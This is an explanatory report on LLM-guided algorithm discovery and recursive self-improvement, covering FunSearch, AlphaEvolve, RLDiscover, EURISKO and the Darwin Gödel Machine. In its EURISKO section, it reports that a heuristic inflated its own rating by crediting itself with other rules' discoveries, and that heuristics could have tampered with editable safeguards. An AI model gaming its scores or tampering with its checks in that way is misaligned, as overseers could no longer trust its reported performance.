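FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, set the pattern for most later work. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The aim is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and three points are on a line if their numbers in every position add up to a multiple of three. With n = 8 there are 3^8 = 6,561 points, and far too many possible sets to try them all.

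The researchers wrote a fixed program that builds a collection greedily. It repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority, skipping any point that would complete a line. FunSearch only had to evolve the function that sets the priorities, which at first gave every point the same value. If the program then takes the points in numerical order, it ends up with exactly those that contain no 2, which makes 2^8 = 256. One cycle of the search goes as follows:

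1. **Sample.** FunSearch keeps its programs in separate populations called islands. It picks an island and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. **Prompt.** It puts the two functions into a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, and adds the heading of a third version with nothing under it. The language model writes the third version.
3. **Run.** The computer builds a collection with the new priorities. It discards programs that crash or take too much time or memory.
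4. **Score.** The score is the number of points in the collection.
5. **Store.** The new program joins the island. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a good program from a surviving one.

After about a million samples, FunSearch found a program that builds a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had managed before. But only 4 of 140 runs reached this result, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026).

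AlphaEvolve uses the same cycle on a larger scale. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares it with FunSearch, which evolved a single function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of several hundred lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It also benefits from larger language models, which FunSearch did not. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate solutions. Any ceiling on this kind of search seems to rise with the quality of the model.

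### Why the proposals look familiar

AutoML-Zero picked each instruction it inserted at random, with roughly equal odds for every possible one. If the taxi program lacks the line that multiplies the step by the distance, a random insertion in the right place has a 1 in 65,000 chance of supplying it, given the 65,000 forms assumed earlier. A language model writes code one token at a time, using probabilities learned from existing text. Many published programs contain some version of this line, so a model might add it in half of its attempts.

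The more probability a language model gives to familiar code, the less it leaves for everything else. It might produce a good update rule unlike anything in its training data less than once in a billion attempts. Random mutation could then find such a rule sooner, if testing each candidate took little enough compute. *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery* (Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as restricting the search to a learned subset of all programs.

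That subset can change during the search because the prompt contains earlier programs. If an unusual program scores well, FunSearch shows it to the model, which makes similar programs more likely in the next round. The search can therefore move away from familiar code, but only if each version along the way scores well enough to be kept.

In practice, much of what these systems do is adjust existing programs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four such systems on problems in mathematics and competitive programming, and had a language model classify every edit. The most common edits changed numerical settings. Edits that changed a program's structure were rarer, but their odds of raising the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the added lines were exact copies of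 lines deleted earlier.

Pelleriti and colleagues also took 15 programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimiser, allowing 24 tests for each. Thirteen of the tuned programs matched or beat the best program from the whole run. The later part of these runs therefore achieved little that ordinary tuning could not. The result is less informative about the early part, when the structure of the programs took shape.

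### Discovery or recall?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result on an open problem is a clear sign that a discovery is new. This is convincing for cap sets, since the model could hardly have copied a 512-point set if nobody had published one. But the argument depends on the researchers knowing the best existing result. The AlphaEvolve team claimed to have the first method with 48 multiplications, but Kaporin had already announced one.

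Learning algorithms usually have no such record to beat. An old technique can get the highest score on a benchmark simply because nobody has tried it there, so a language model that gets a high score may still have recalled a known technique.

Even in mathematics, it can be hard to tell whether a system has discovered something or reproduced what people already knew. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's construction matched a published one almost everywhere, apart from simple changes of variable. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, and they saw the result as a great example of the system finding deep structure. But the paper may well have been in the language model's training data.

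Another of their experiments shows that a model may need little prompting. A Nikodym set in a plane of q × q points is a set such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The goal is to find small sets, which leave out as many points as possible. Without any hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. The researchers then told it only that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, and it soon found sets that came close. For q of around 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, this raises the number of omitted points from about 90,000 to a million. Such sets were already in the literature, so the hint may have helped the model recall them, or it may only have led the model to keep searching.

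### Making models forget

A cleaner test would be to train a model on data that leave out a known algorithm and see whether it can invent that algorithm, but this would cost far too much for large models. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used a cheaper substitute called unlearning. They further trained an ordinary model with questions about one algorithm, rewarding readable answers that revealed nothing about it. They did this separately for 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's for finding shortest paths and Strassen's for multiplying matrices.

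Each altered model then got a programming task that required an algorithm as fast as the one it had unlearned. It could run code and revise its solution after feedback. A solution succeeded if it passed every test within the time limit. The researchers made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help: no hint, a general hint about the approach, and an explanation of every step.

| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
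|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% (6 of 20) | 13.3% (9 of 20) | 46.6% (16 of 20) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% (10 of 20) | 38.8% (13 of 20) | 72.5% (20 of 20) |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% (11 of 20) | 40.5% (14 of 20) | 73.2% (20 of 20) |

The percentages are average success rates, and the numbers in brackets are how many algorithms each model recovered at least once. Without hints, 9 of the 20 algorithms, including Strassen's, were not recovered by any of the three models. With step-by-step hints, Gemma recovered Strassen's method in 88 per cent of attempts, so it could evidently write the program once it had the idea. Before unlearning, the two stronger models could solve nearly all the tasks, so their usual success depended heavily on having seen the answers.

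A second experiment left the models unchanged but prevented them from writing the algorithm's name. The average success rate of four models, two of them with around 30 billion parameters, fell by 23 percentage points. Names seem to help models retrieve what they know. But these models still solved 92.5 per cent of the tasks at least once, down from 98.8 per cent, so they could usually reach the answer without writing the name.

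Unlearning may leave traces of an algorithm, which would make a model look more inventive than it is, or damage other abilities, which would make it look less inventive. After Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, a method for assigning workers to jobs, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82 to 53 per cent, so its failure to reinvent the algorithm is weak evidence that it lacks inventiveness. Qwen3-4B-Thinking also failed, and its failure is better evidence because it still scored 80 per cent, about the same as before.

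There are stronger reasons not to treat these results as a ceiling. The models in the unlearning experiment had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the leading models are far more capable. The number of attempts was also small. A model that wrote a given algorithm once in 1,000 attempts on average would have an 88 per cent chance of never writing it in 128 attempts, but would write it about 1,000 times in a million, the number of samples FunSearch used. Zhao and colleagues kept no population of partial solutions, and none of their 20 targets was a learning algorithm. The experiment does show that a model's ability to use an algorithm is poor evidence that it could invent it.

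### Banning the standard parts

Another way to limit recall is to forbid the obvious answers. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* bans three ideas that most of the field relies on. One is the actor-critic structure, in which one part of the agent chooses actions and another estimates their value. The others are bootstrapping and the temporal-difference error, which is the gap between an estimate of future reward and a better-informed estimate one step later.

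GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, two leading models of late 2025, wrote the candidate programs. The search kept the agent's network and optimiser fixed and evolved the rest of the learning procedure. In 65 per cent of cases the model rewrote one major part of an existing program, and in the rest it combined two programs. The search favoured pairs that scored well but differed in their code. The researchers trained every candidate on five standard control tasks, five times each, and averaged its best scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

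These 25 training runs per candidate made the search slow. One generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors, so ten generations would take 12 or 13 days. The researchers ran the search twice with each model. The best programs from GPT-5.2 reached 0.65 to 0.69, while those from Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47. The search procedure was the same, so the difference probably comes from the models, although two searches per model are too few to be sure.

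The researchers kept the best program from each GPT-5.2 run and tuned its constants. They compared both with four standard algorithms (PPO, A2C, DQN and SAC) on ten tasks, five of them new. The table omits two easy tasks on which all the programs with the best average tied at the maximum score. Higher scores are better on every task.

| Task | Used in the search? | Best standard algorithm | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
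|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 (PPO) | −106 | −109 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250 (DQN) | 241 | 261 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −62 (DQN) | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 (PPO) | 248 | 220 |
| Reacher | No | −2.1 (SAC) | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 (PPO, SAC) | −27.2 | −39.9 |

An evolved program came first on three tasks, and by a large margin on Swimmer, which was not used in the search. SAC was far ahead on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The scores somewhat overstate the evolved programs' performance, because they come from the best point in training and the agents often got worse afterwards.

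CG-FPD, the better of the two on most tasks, learns by planning. It trains a model of its environment, simulates many short sequences of actions, and scores each by its predicted reward. It then refines the most promising sequences, averages their first actions, giving more weight to higher scores, and trains the agent to choose an action close to that average. Suppose three sequences begin by steering 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 to the right and score 1, 2 and 3. With weights proportional to e^score, they count for 9, 24 and 67 per cent, so the agent learns to steer about 0.83 to the right. DF-CWP-CP also simulates short futures, but it adjusts the agent directly by calculating how the agent's actions affect the predicted outcome. It gives less weight to uncertain predictions and favours situations where the agent's actions make a difference.

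These programs work without the banned parts. When the researchers added an estimate of future reward back into CG-FPD's planner, its best scores fell on all three tasks they reported. But the ideas are familiar. The planner refines its plans with the cross-entropy method, which researchers were using to plan with learned models by 2018, and training an agent to copy a planner is older still. Banning one family of known ideas led the search to another, even though the prompt had also told the language model to avoid cross-entropy methods and imitation learning.

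### Editing algorithms that already work

*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and starts from complete versions of SAC, PPO and DQN. It divides each algorithm into five components, such as the measure of error and the way the agent explores. A language model first edits one component at a time, and the search gives more attempts to the components where edits have helped most. Later edits can change several components at once.

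Every candidate algorithm gets one training run of 50,000 steps, promising ones get two runs of 200,000, and five finalists get three runs of a million. Fully testing 230 candidates would take about 1,330 hours of processor time, but this procedure takes about 87. The researchers acknowledge that it can discard algorithms that start slowly, which is the weakness of early stopping described in the previous section.

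The evolved programs beat their starting points in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 40 per cent for SAC, 84 per cent for PPO and 32 per cent for DQN. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the average score rose from 5 to 1,825, a factor of 363, but it varied enormously between training runs. On a similar task, three runs of one evolved program scored 2.9, 3.9 and 2,887.

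These large gains depend on a weak initial implementation. When Li and colleagues repeated the search on nine tasks, starting from well-known open-source versions of SAC, the median gain shrank to 2.6 per cent. On HalfCheetah, the search improved their own version from 5,094 to 9,054, while the open-source version scored 11,002 before the search and 11,065 after it. Most of the search's gain on this task was therefore performance that a good human implementation already provided.

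The evolved programs beat the starting program on all nine tasks, partly because the researchers chose the best of five finalists by their scores in the final test. If the finalists and the starting program were all equally good, the best finalist would still beat the starting program five times out of six, and would do so on all nine tasks about 19 per cent of the time. Gains of 0.4 or 0.6 per cent are therefore no evidence of improvement. The gains of 20 per cent or more on three tasks are harder to dismiss, but each figure comes from only three training runs.

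In 16 of the 17 tasks, the best SAC program replaced the squared error with a loss that limits the influence of large errors, such as the Huber loss. With the squared error, an error of 10 pulls on the estimate ten times as hard as an error of 1. With a Huber loss that becomes linear above 1, both pull equally hard. Peter Huber proposed this loss in 1964, and DQN limited the influence of large errors in the same way in 2015.

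Another frequent change affects how SAC uses its two estimates of future reward. The standard version always uses the lower one to avoid overestimating the reward. Many of the evolved programs blend the lower estimate with the average, and change the blend during training. If the estimates are 10 and 14, for example, the value used might move from 12 at the start to 10 at the end. Li and colleagues call this "a schedule never previously proposed for SAC". That may be true of the exact schedule, but a 2021 method by Ted Moskovitz and colleagues also varied the degree of pessimism during training, choosing it by trial and error.

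Some of these programs help on more than one task. The researchers tried four of them on other movement tasks, and three improved on the standard version in six or seven of eight cases, but the fourth in only two. The fourth program switched its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, while the program the researchers single out as transferring well used the fraction of training completed. This is another case of hyperparameter coupling, and a reader of the code could have spotted it in advance.

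### How new are they?

The tests from earlier in the report give similar verdicts on both projects.

| Test | CG-FPD | RLDiscover's versions of SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Code and behaviour | Passes | Passes |
| Mechanism | Unusual combination of known parts | Small changes to known parts |
| Publication | Close precedents | Close precedents |
| Performance | Ahead on a few tasks, far behind on others | Large gains over weak code, small ones over strong code |
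| Use | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| Independence | Weak, since the model knew the literature | Weaker, since the search also began with SAC |

CG-FPD is more original than RLDiscover, but RLDiscover's changes are probably more useful because they can improve an algorithm that people already rely on. Neither project found a new principle of learning. The CG-FPD paper attributes this to both the search space and the limits of the language model.

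The best evidence gives little reason to expect that asking models for stranger proposals would help. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same evolutionary search with 15 language models on eight tasks, such as planning routes and finding equations to fit data. They measured the novelty of each of about 72,000 proposals by its distance from the most similar earlier one in the run. Models that made more novel proposals did not get better final results, while those that frequently improved a little on the best solution so far did much better. Novelty raised the chance of an improvement only when the search was already concentrating on a promising area.

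Part of this is true almost by definition, because a run that keeps improving on its best solution tends to end with a good one. The finding about novelty avoids this problem but has a narrow scope. The models were old by 2026 standards, the tasks included no learning algorithms, and a proposal could be novel within a run and still be common knowledge. The search also bred only from the top fifth of its population, so an original idea that scored badly at first had little chance of surviving, however good it might have become. The study therefore shows that this kind of search favors refinement, so it is better suited to small changes like RLDiscover's than to finding a new principle.

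### Have models gone beyond their training data in mathematics?

In mathematics, language models have clearly produced results that nobody had found before. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could not exceed about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, so the exponent would approach 1 as n grew. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture with an infinite family of arrangements of points for which the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

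The model could not have recalled this answer, because the accepted belief was the opposite. But when Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians published a simplified version of the proof, they found that it relies crucially on ideas that, at least in retrospect, go back to earlier work in number theory. Judged by its mechanism, the proof combines known parts. It still meets the standard this report set earlier for calling a combination a discovery, because together the parts did something that none had done before. Physics World reported that Arul Shankar, one of the nine, concluded that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas".

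The second case, in July, was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere, and the map has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The conjecture was that a polynomial inverse exists whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, crediting Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map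 is very quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

These results refute the strong claim that language models can only return what people have already written. They also make it seem more likely that the failures in the unlearning experiment reflect a limit of small models. In late 2025, Georgiev and colleagues judged AlphaEvolve best at results "already within reach of current mathematics" and probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. Within a year, other AI systems had settled two problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

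The ability to combine ideas from distant fields carries over to learning algorithms. A model that can apply number theory to a question about points in a plane might also use a technique from physics or statistics to improve an optimiser. Algorithm design is also partly mathematics, so a model could derive an update rule from a precise goal and prove that it converges, which would leave less to settle by experiment.

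A new learning algorithm is harder to check than a mathematical counterexample. One counterexample is enough to disprove a conjecture, and a computer can confirm the one to the Jacobian conjecture almost at once. A claim that one learning algorithm is better than another covers many tasks, including some that nobody has tried yet, and each test is slow and noisy. In RLDiscover, one full evaluation took between 4 and 10 hours of processor time, and the result could still depend on which of the three training runs succeeded. A search for learning algorithms also has to train every candidate that looks plausible, whereas a model working on mathematics can reject a wrong idea by finding the flaw in it.

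### Does this vindicate search from primitives?

AutoML-Zero starts from elementary operations and little human knowledge. Language-model-guided search keeps its cycle of testing and selection, but the language model brings in most of what people have published. The success of these searches therefore supports selection as a method, but it cannot show that a search without this knowledge could find learning algorithms. For example, if GPT-5.2 writes a program that uses gradient descent, that doesn't show whether evolution would have found gradient descent without the model.

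In practice, program search with language models has largely replaced search without them, mainly because testing candidates takes a lot of compute. The search that produced CG-FPD tested 24 candidates per island in each generation, or 240 per island over the whole run, while AutoML-Zero could test a trillion. A blind search with only 240 attempts would need a prior about four billion times better than AutoML-Zero's to have the same chance of success, and at present only language models come close to providing one.

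Random mutation is still useful when tests take little compute, because it does not favour published ideas. A search could divide its effort between the two priors. Similarly, Georgiev and colleagues found that runs using only the best language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used weaker ones, possibly because the weaker models suggested different approaches.

The two methods can also work together. In most of their experiments, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to write a program that searched for mathematical constructions, rather than to write a construction directly. They ran each program for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and scored it by the best construction it found. One slow call to a language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates. Similarly, to find learning algorithms, a language model could choose the primitives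 and design the mutations, and a fast search could try combinations that the model would hardly ever write itself. The fast search would still need tests that take as little compute as AutoML-Zero's, and researchers would have to check whether the best algorithms it found also worked on larger tasks.

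## Does finding better learning algorithms speed up the search itself?

A better learning algorithm could make the next search faster. An optimiser that trains networks in half the time could halve the time each test takes, and a stronger language model would generate fewer useless programs. If the faster search then finds another improvement that speeds it up again, the process is recursive self-improvement. Whether it accelerates depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

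### When do the rounds get shorter?

Suppose the first round of search takes 30 days. Each improvement makes later search s times faster, but the next improvement is g times harder to find, meaning that the same searcher would need g times as long. After n improvements, the next round takes

30 × (g/s)^n days

The rounds get shorter only if s is greater than g. The table gives the length of the eleventh round, after ten improvements.

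| Growth in difficulty, g | s = 1.01 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no harder) | 27 days | 42 minutes |
| 1.05 | 44 days | 69 minutes |
| 1.5 | 4.3 years | 1.7 days |
| 3 | 4,400 years | 4.7 years |

A 1 per cent speed-up leads to acceleration only if difficulty grows by less than 1 per cent per round. Doubling the speed shortens the rounds if difficulty less than doubles, but they get longer if it triples. When the speed-up factor s stays above the difficulty growth factor g, an endless series of rounds takes a finite time, 30 / (1 − g/s) days. With s = 2 and g = 1.5, that is 120 days. In practice the rounds would stop shrinking well before then, because a computer needs some minimum time to run a test.

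The value of s has to describe the whole round. If testing takes 90 per cent of the time and an improvement only speeds up the writing of candidates, the round can become at most 1.11 times faster. Extra hardware can also shorten rounds when self-improvement alone would not. If the computing budget doubles between rounds, the rounds get shorter whenever 2s exceeds g, so faster progress doesn't prove that self-improvement is causing it.

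### Most searches never closed the loop

In most of the searches described so far, the discovered algorithm did not run the search. AutoML-Zero's best program classified photographs, while a fixed evolutionary procedure chose and mutated programs. DiscoRL's rule trained agents to play games but did not train itself. Even Lion can't easily speed up the search for a better optimiser, because each candidate has to train the proxy network itself to get a score.

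Schmidhuber's 2002 problem solver had part of this feedback loop, since one stored solution made the search for the next about 1,000 times faster. That is a very large s, but it applies to a single step between two tasks that a person had chosen.

The closest case involving learning algorithms is a 2021 experiment by Luke Metz and colleagues at Google, which *Darwin Gödel Machine* cites as an early form of self-improvement. They used a population of neural-network optimisers to train itself. Progress was slow at first, when the optimisers were nearly random, and became much faster as they improved. A standard optimiser such as Adam could have provided much of that speed from the beginning, so the experiment provides little evidence about acceleration beyond what existing human-designed optimisers can achieve.

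### EURISKO

The best-known early attempt at the full loop is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. It grew out of AM, a program that explored elementary mathematics by altering short pieces of code, using rules of thumb called heuristics to choose which changes to try. Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* explains that AM worked because many useful mathematical ideas are very short in the programming language Lisp, so a small change to one often produced another. As AM built on its discoveries, their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Its heuristics stayed the same, and the changes they suggested now rarely produced anything useful.

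EURISKO could change its heuristics as well. One heuristic was to generalise any rule that had often succeeded. Applying it, EURISKO took a successful rule and replaced AND with OR in its conditions. The new rule seemed relevant far more often but never was, so EURISKO deleted it and created a rule against such replacements.

At first, changes of this kind almost always produced useless rules. According to Lenat, this was because each heuristic consisted of large blocks of code, some more than a page long, and a small change to a large block usually breaks it. He gradually split the heuristics into many small parts, each with a specific purpose. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same kinds of changes began to produce valuable heuristics again. To keep the pieces short, EURISKO needed a new type of part for about every seven heuristics it found.

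Some of the heuristics EURISKO learned clearly sped up search. In a simulation of biological evolution, it identified which traits had changed together in successful animals and began to mutate them together. The simulated animals hardly improved with random mutation, but they improved quickly with the heuristics. EURISKO also designed the fleet that won a 1981 tournament of the war game Traveller, "with some help from its inventor", according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer With a Mind of Its Own*. The fleet designs took more than a thousand hours of processor time.

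The loop failed when EURISKO changed its own control code. Lenat had made that code editable, but he reports that changing it "always resulted in bugs", which he blamed partly on the program's limited programming knowledge. One new heuristic also earned almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could have tampered with any safeguard in the editable code in the same way, so Lenat added a small layer of code that they could not modify.

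The 1983 paper ended optimistically, but Lenat soon turned to Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. LessWrong's page on EURISKO says he started Cyc to supply EURISKO with general knowledge. His explanation had therefore widened from how EURISKO stored its heuristics to include how little it knew about the world.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about the lesson of EURISKO in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. He thought it stalled because each self-improvement led to too few others, and because it lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search space. In his view, a more intelligent program with the same access to its own code might therefore not stall. Hanson agreed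 with Lenat that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. On that view, a clever design for self-modification matters less than a large store of knowledge, which many people have to build up over time.

Language models contain a great deal of knowledge and can write working code, so both explanations are now weaker reasons to expect another stall. But we can't tell from either explanation how quickly improvements become harder to find. The historical evidence is also thin. In the comments on *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a forum post, sceptics complain that other researchers accepted Lenat's account without the usual evidence. The source code became available only after his death in 2023, when people found it in Stanford's archives.

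### A proof before every change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that he calls a "theoretically optimal self-improver", would prevent harmful self-changes by requiring a proof. While the machine does its ordinary work, a second process searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, code, environment and the reward it should maximise. The machine rewrites itself only after proving that switching to the new code now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search for something better. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher, whereas the proof searcher in Hutter's fastest algorithm always stays the same.

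The condition is very demanding because the machine must compare each rewrite with further searching. If a rewrite would save one hour on each future task, the machine would still have to prove that adopting it is better than keeping the old code and searching for a rewrite that might save ten. If the axioms are right, every change the machine makes is good. But it may never make one, because some improvements have no proof and others have proofs that are too long to find.

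No practical system has followed from the design, because it is hard to prove in advance that a change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* gives the example that even a testing tool that helps a coding agent in one set-up can confuse it in another. AI systems that prove hard theorems would shorten the search for a proof, but they would not supply axioms for predicting how a language model will behave on future tasks. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, but the leading systems built from such agents rely on tests instead of proofs.

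### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, improves coding agents. An agent consists of a language model and the surrounding code, often called a scaffold, which provides its tools, instructions and working routine. In each of 80 rounds, the DGM works as follows:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. A language model studies records of the parent's performance and proposes a change.
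3. The parent makes the change to its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. The archive keeps the new agent if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The final step keeps agents that may lead to better ones, even if they score lower themselves. In one run, two changes lowered an agent's score but eventually led to descendants that beat every earlier agent. The useful changes included replacing exact pieces of text instead of rewriting whole files, and making several attempts at a task before choosing the best one.

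Two later systems build on the DGM. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the procedure that proposes improvements editable too. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave the agent more evidence for each edit, such as the record of an unrelated agent that had solved the same task. SWE-bench tests agents on problems from real software projects, and Polyglot tests them on exercises in several programming languages.

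| System | Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, subset | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The rows don't allow a fair comparison of the methods, because the Mendel Gödel Machine used a much newer language model. But all the gains are large, required no retraining of the model, and carried over to other models. The agent that the DGM evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19 per cent for the first agent. With o3-mini, the scores were 33 and 23 per cent. Scaffolds don't help with everything. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that SICA, a similar self-editing agent, gained nothing over the bare model on tests of mathematical and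 scientific reasoning.

The DGM did not change its language model's weights, its benchmark, its rules for choosing parents or the way it wrote instructions for each change. Hyperagents made those instructions editable but kept the rest fixed in its main experiments. These systems used improved agents to carry out further search, but none of them searched for a new way to train a model. The DGM paper left rewriting training code to future work because of the computing it would take.

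People also made the largest changes to the search itself. For example, researchers built the Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor to the DGM, after finding that the agents with the best benchmark scores are not always the best at producing better agents. They therefore had it rate an agent partly by its descendants' scores. If agent A scores 50 per cent and its descendants average 48, while agent B scores 45 and its descendants average 55, B is the better parent. Other researchers devised the comparisons in the Mendel Gödel Machine.

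### Did the gains speed up further gains?

As a control, the DGM's designers had the first agent make every change in a run, so better agents never took over the editing. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full DGM did better on both benchmarks. Self-improvement therefore helped the search, so s was greater than 1, but it may not have been greater than g. Suppose the original searcher needs 10 days for one improvement and 20 for the next, so g is 2. If an improved searcher finds the second in 16 days instead of 20, s is 1.25, but the second round still takes 6 days longer than the first.

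One run of the DGM on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* leaves open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

Hyperagents most directly measures whether the searcher itself gets better. The team first ran the system for 100 rounds on two tasks, predicting whether conferences would accept research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot. They then moved the resulting agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and froze the improver, the part that proposes improvements. Within 50 rounds, the evolved improver produced a grader that scored 0.63 in the median run, where 1 is perfect. The original improver scored 0 in the same number of rounds. Transferring only the evolved improver gave nearly the same benefit as transferring the whole agent, so the system had learned something general about making improvements. For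 example, it had begun recording scores and noting why earlier changes had failed.

The score of 0 exaggerates the difference, because the first grader failed only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The gap was also smaller in longer runs, in which the improver could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the system scored 0.64 when it started from the transferred agents and 0.61 from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the search a much faster start, but there is little sign that the search kept accelerating. The transferred agents had already reached 0.63 after 50 rounds in the other experiment, so another 150 rounds and an editable improver may have added only 0.01. Zhang and colleagues say that gains become harder at higher scores and that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

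### AlphaEvolve and Gemini

AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini models to write programs, has sped up the training of Gemini itself by finding a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. Novikov and colleagues report that this made an important kernel 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

As in the FastKernels tests, the whole system speeds up much less than the kernel does. A 23 per cent increase in the kernel's speed cuts its own running time by about 19 per cent. If that saves 1 per cent of total training time, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of the total.

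A 1 per cent cut in training time corresponds to s = 1.01 for that part of the loop, and doubling the speed would take about 70 such gains. AlphaEvolve also recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources through better scheduling. Both gains free up computing power and allow the next Gemini model to be finished slightly sooner, but they don't improve AlphaEvolve's proposals. Each turn of this loop takes months.

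The training-time figure leaves out the labour saved. AlphaEvolve cut optimising a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. If engineers' time limits progress more than computing power does, s could be considerably higher than 1.01, though kernels are only a small part of developing a model.

Google has not since published a larger figure for Gemini's training time. Novikov and colleagues give no new figure in their May 2026 update, and Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) repeat the original 23 and 1 per cent in a Google Cloud announcement updated in July 2026. Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips, and say that it found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken months. They also report that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest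 models. Large gains are evidently still available in some systems, but this one did not feed back into the search, because AlphaEvolve does not run on Klarna's model.

### A weak searcher or harder improvements?

Earlier loops may have stalled because the searcher was weak. The clearest evidence is EURISKO, whose changes to its own control code always caused bugs, while agents built on language models can rewrite their own tools and still work. Better models also make better use of the same scaffold, at least in the comparison between the two versions of Claude. If this explanation is right, the old failures are weak evidence of what stronger models will do, because each new model could raise s substantially.

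The other inference is that the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the searcher's ability. AM's discoveries grew too complicated for its methods, and the hyperagents made little apparent progress after their fast start. AlphaEvolve's small effect on Gemini also fits, because experts had already optimised the training code. If so, a stronger model would produce a burst of improvements and stall again once it had found the easier ones.

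We can't tell from flattening benchmark scores which of these explanations is right. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) proves that if a system has a fixed ceiling, its gains must eventually shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 20 per cent can gain at most 80 points, however good its searcher becomes. But the rounds could still be getting shorter. A system that gains 40 points in ten days, then 20 in one day, then 10 in two hours is accelerating even though its gains per round are shrinking.

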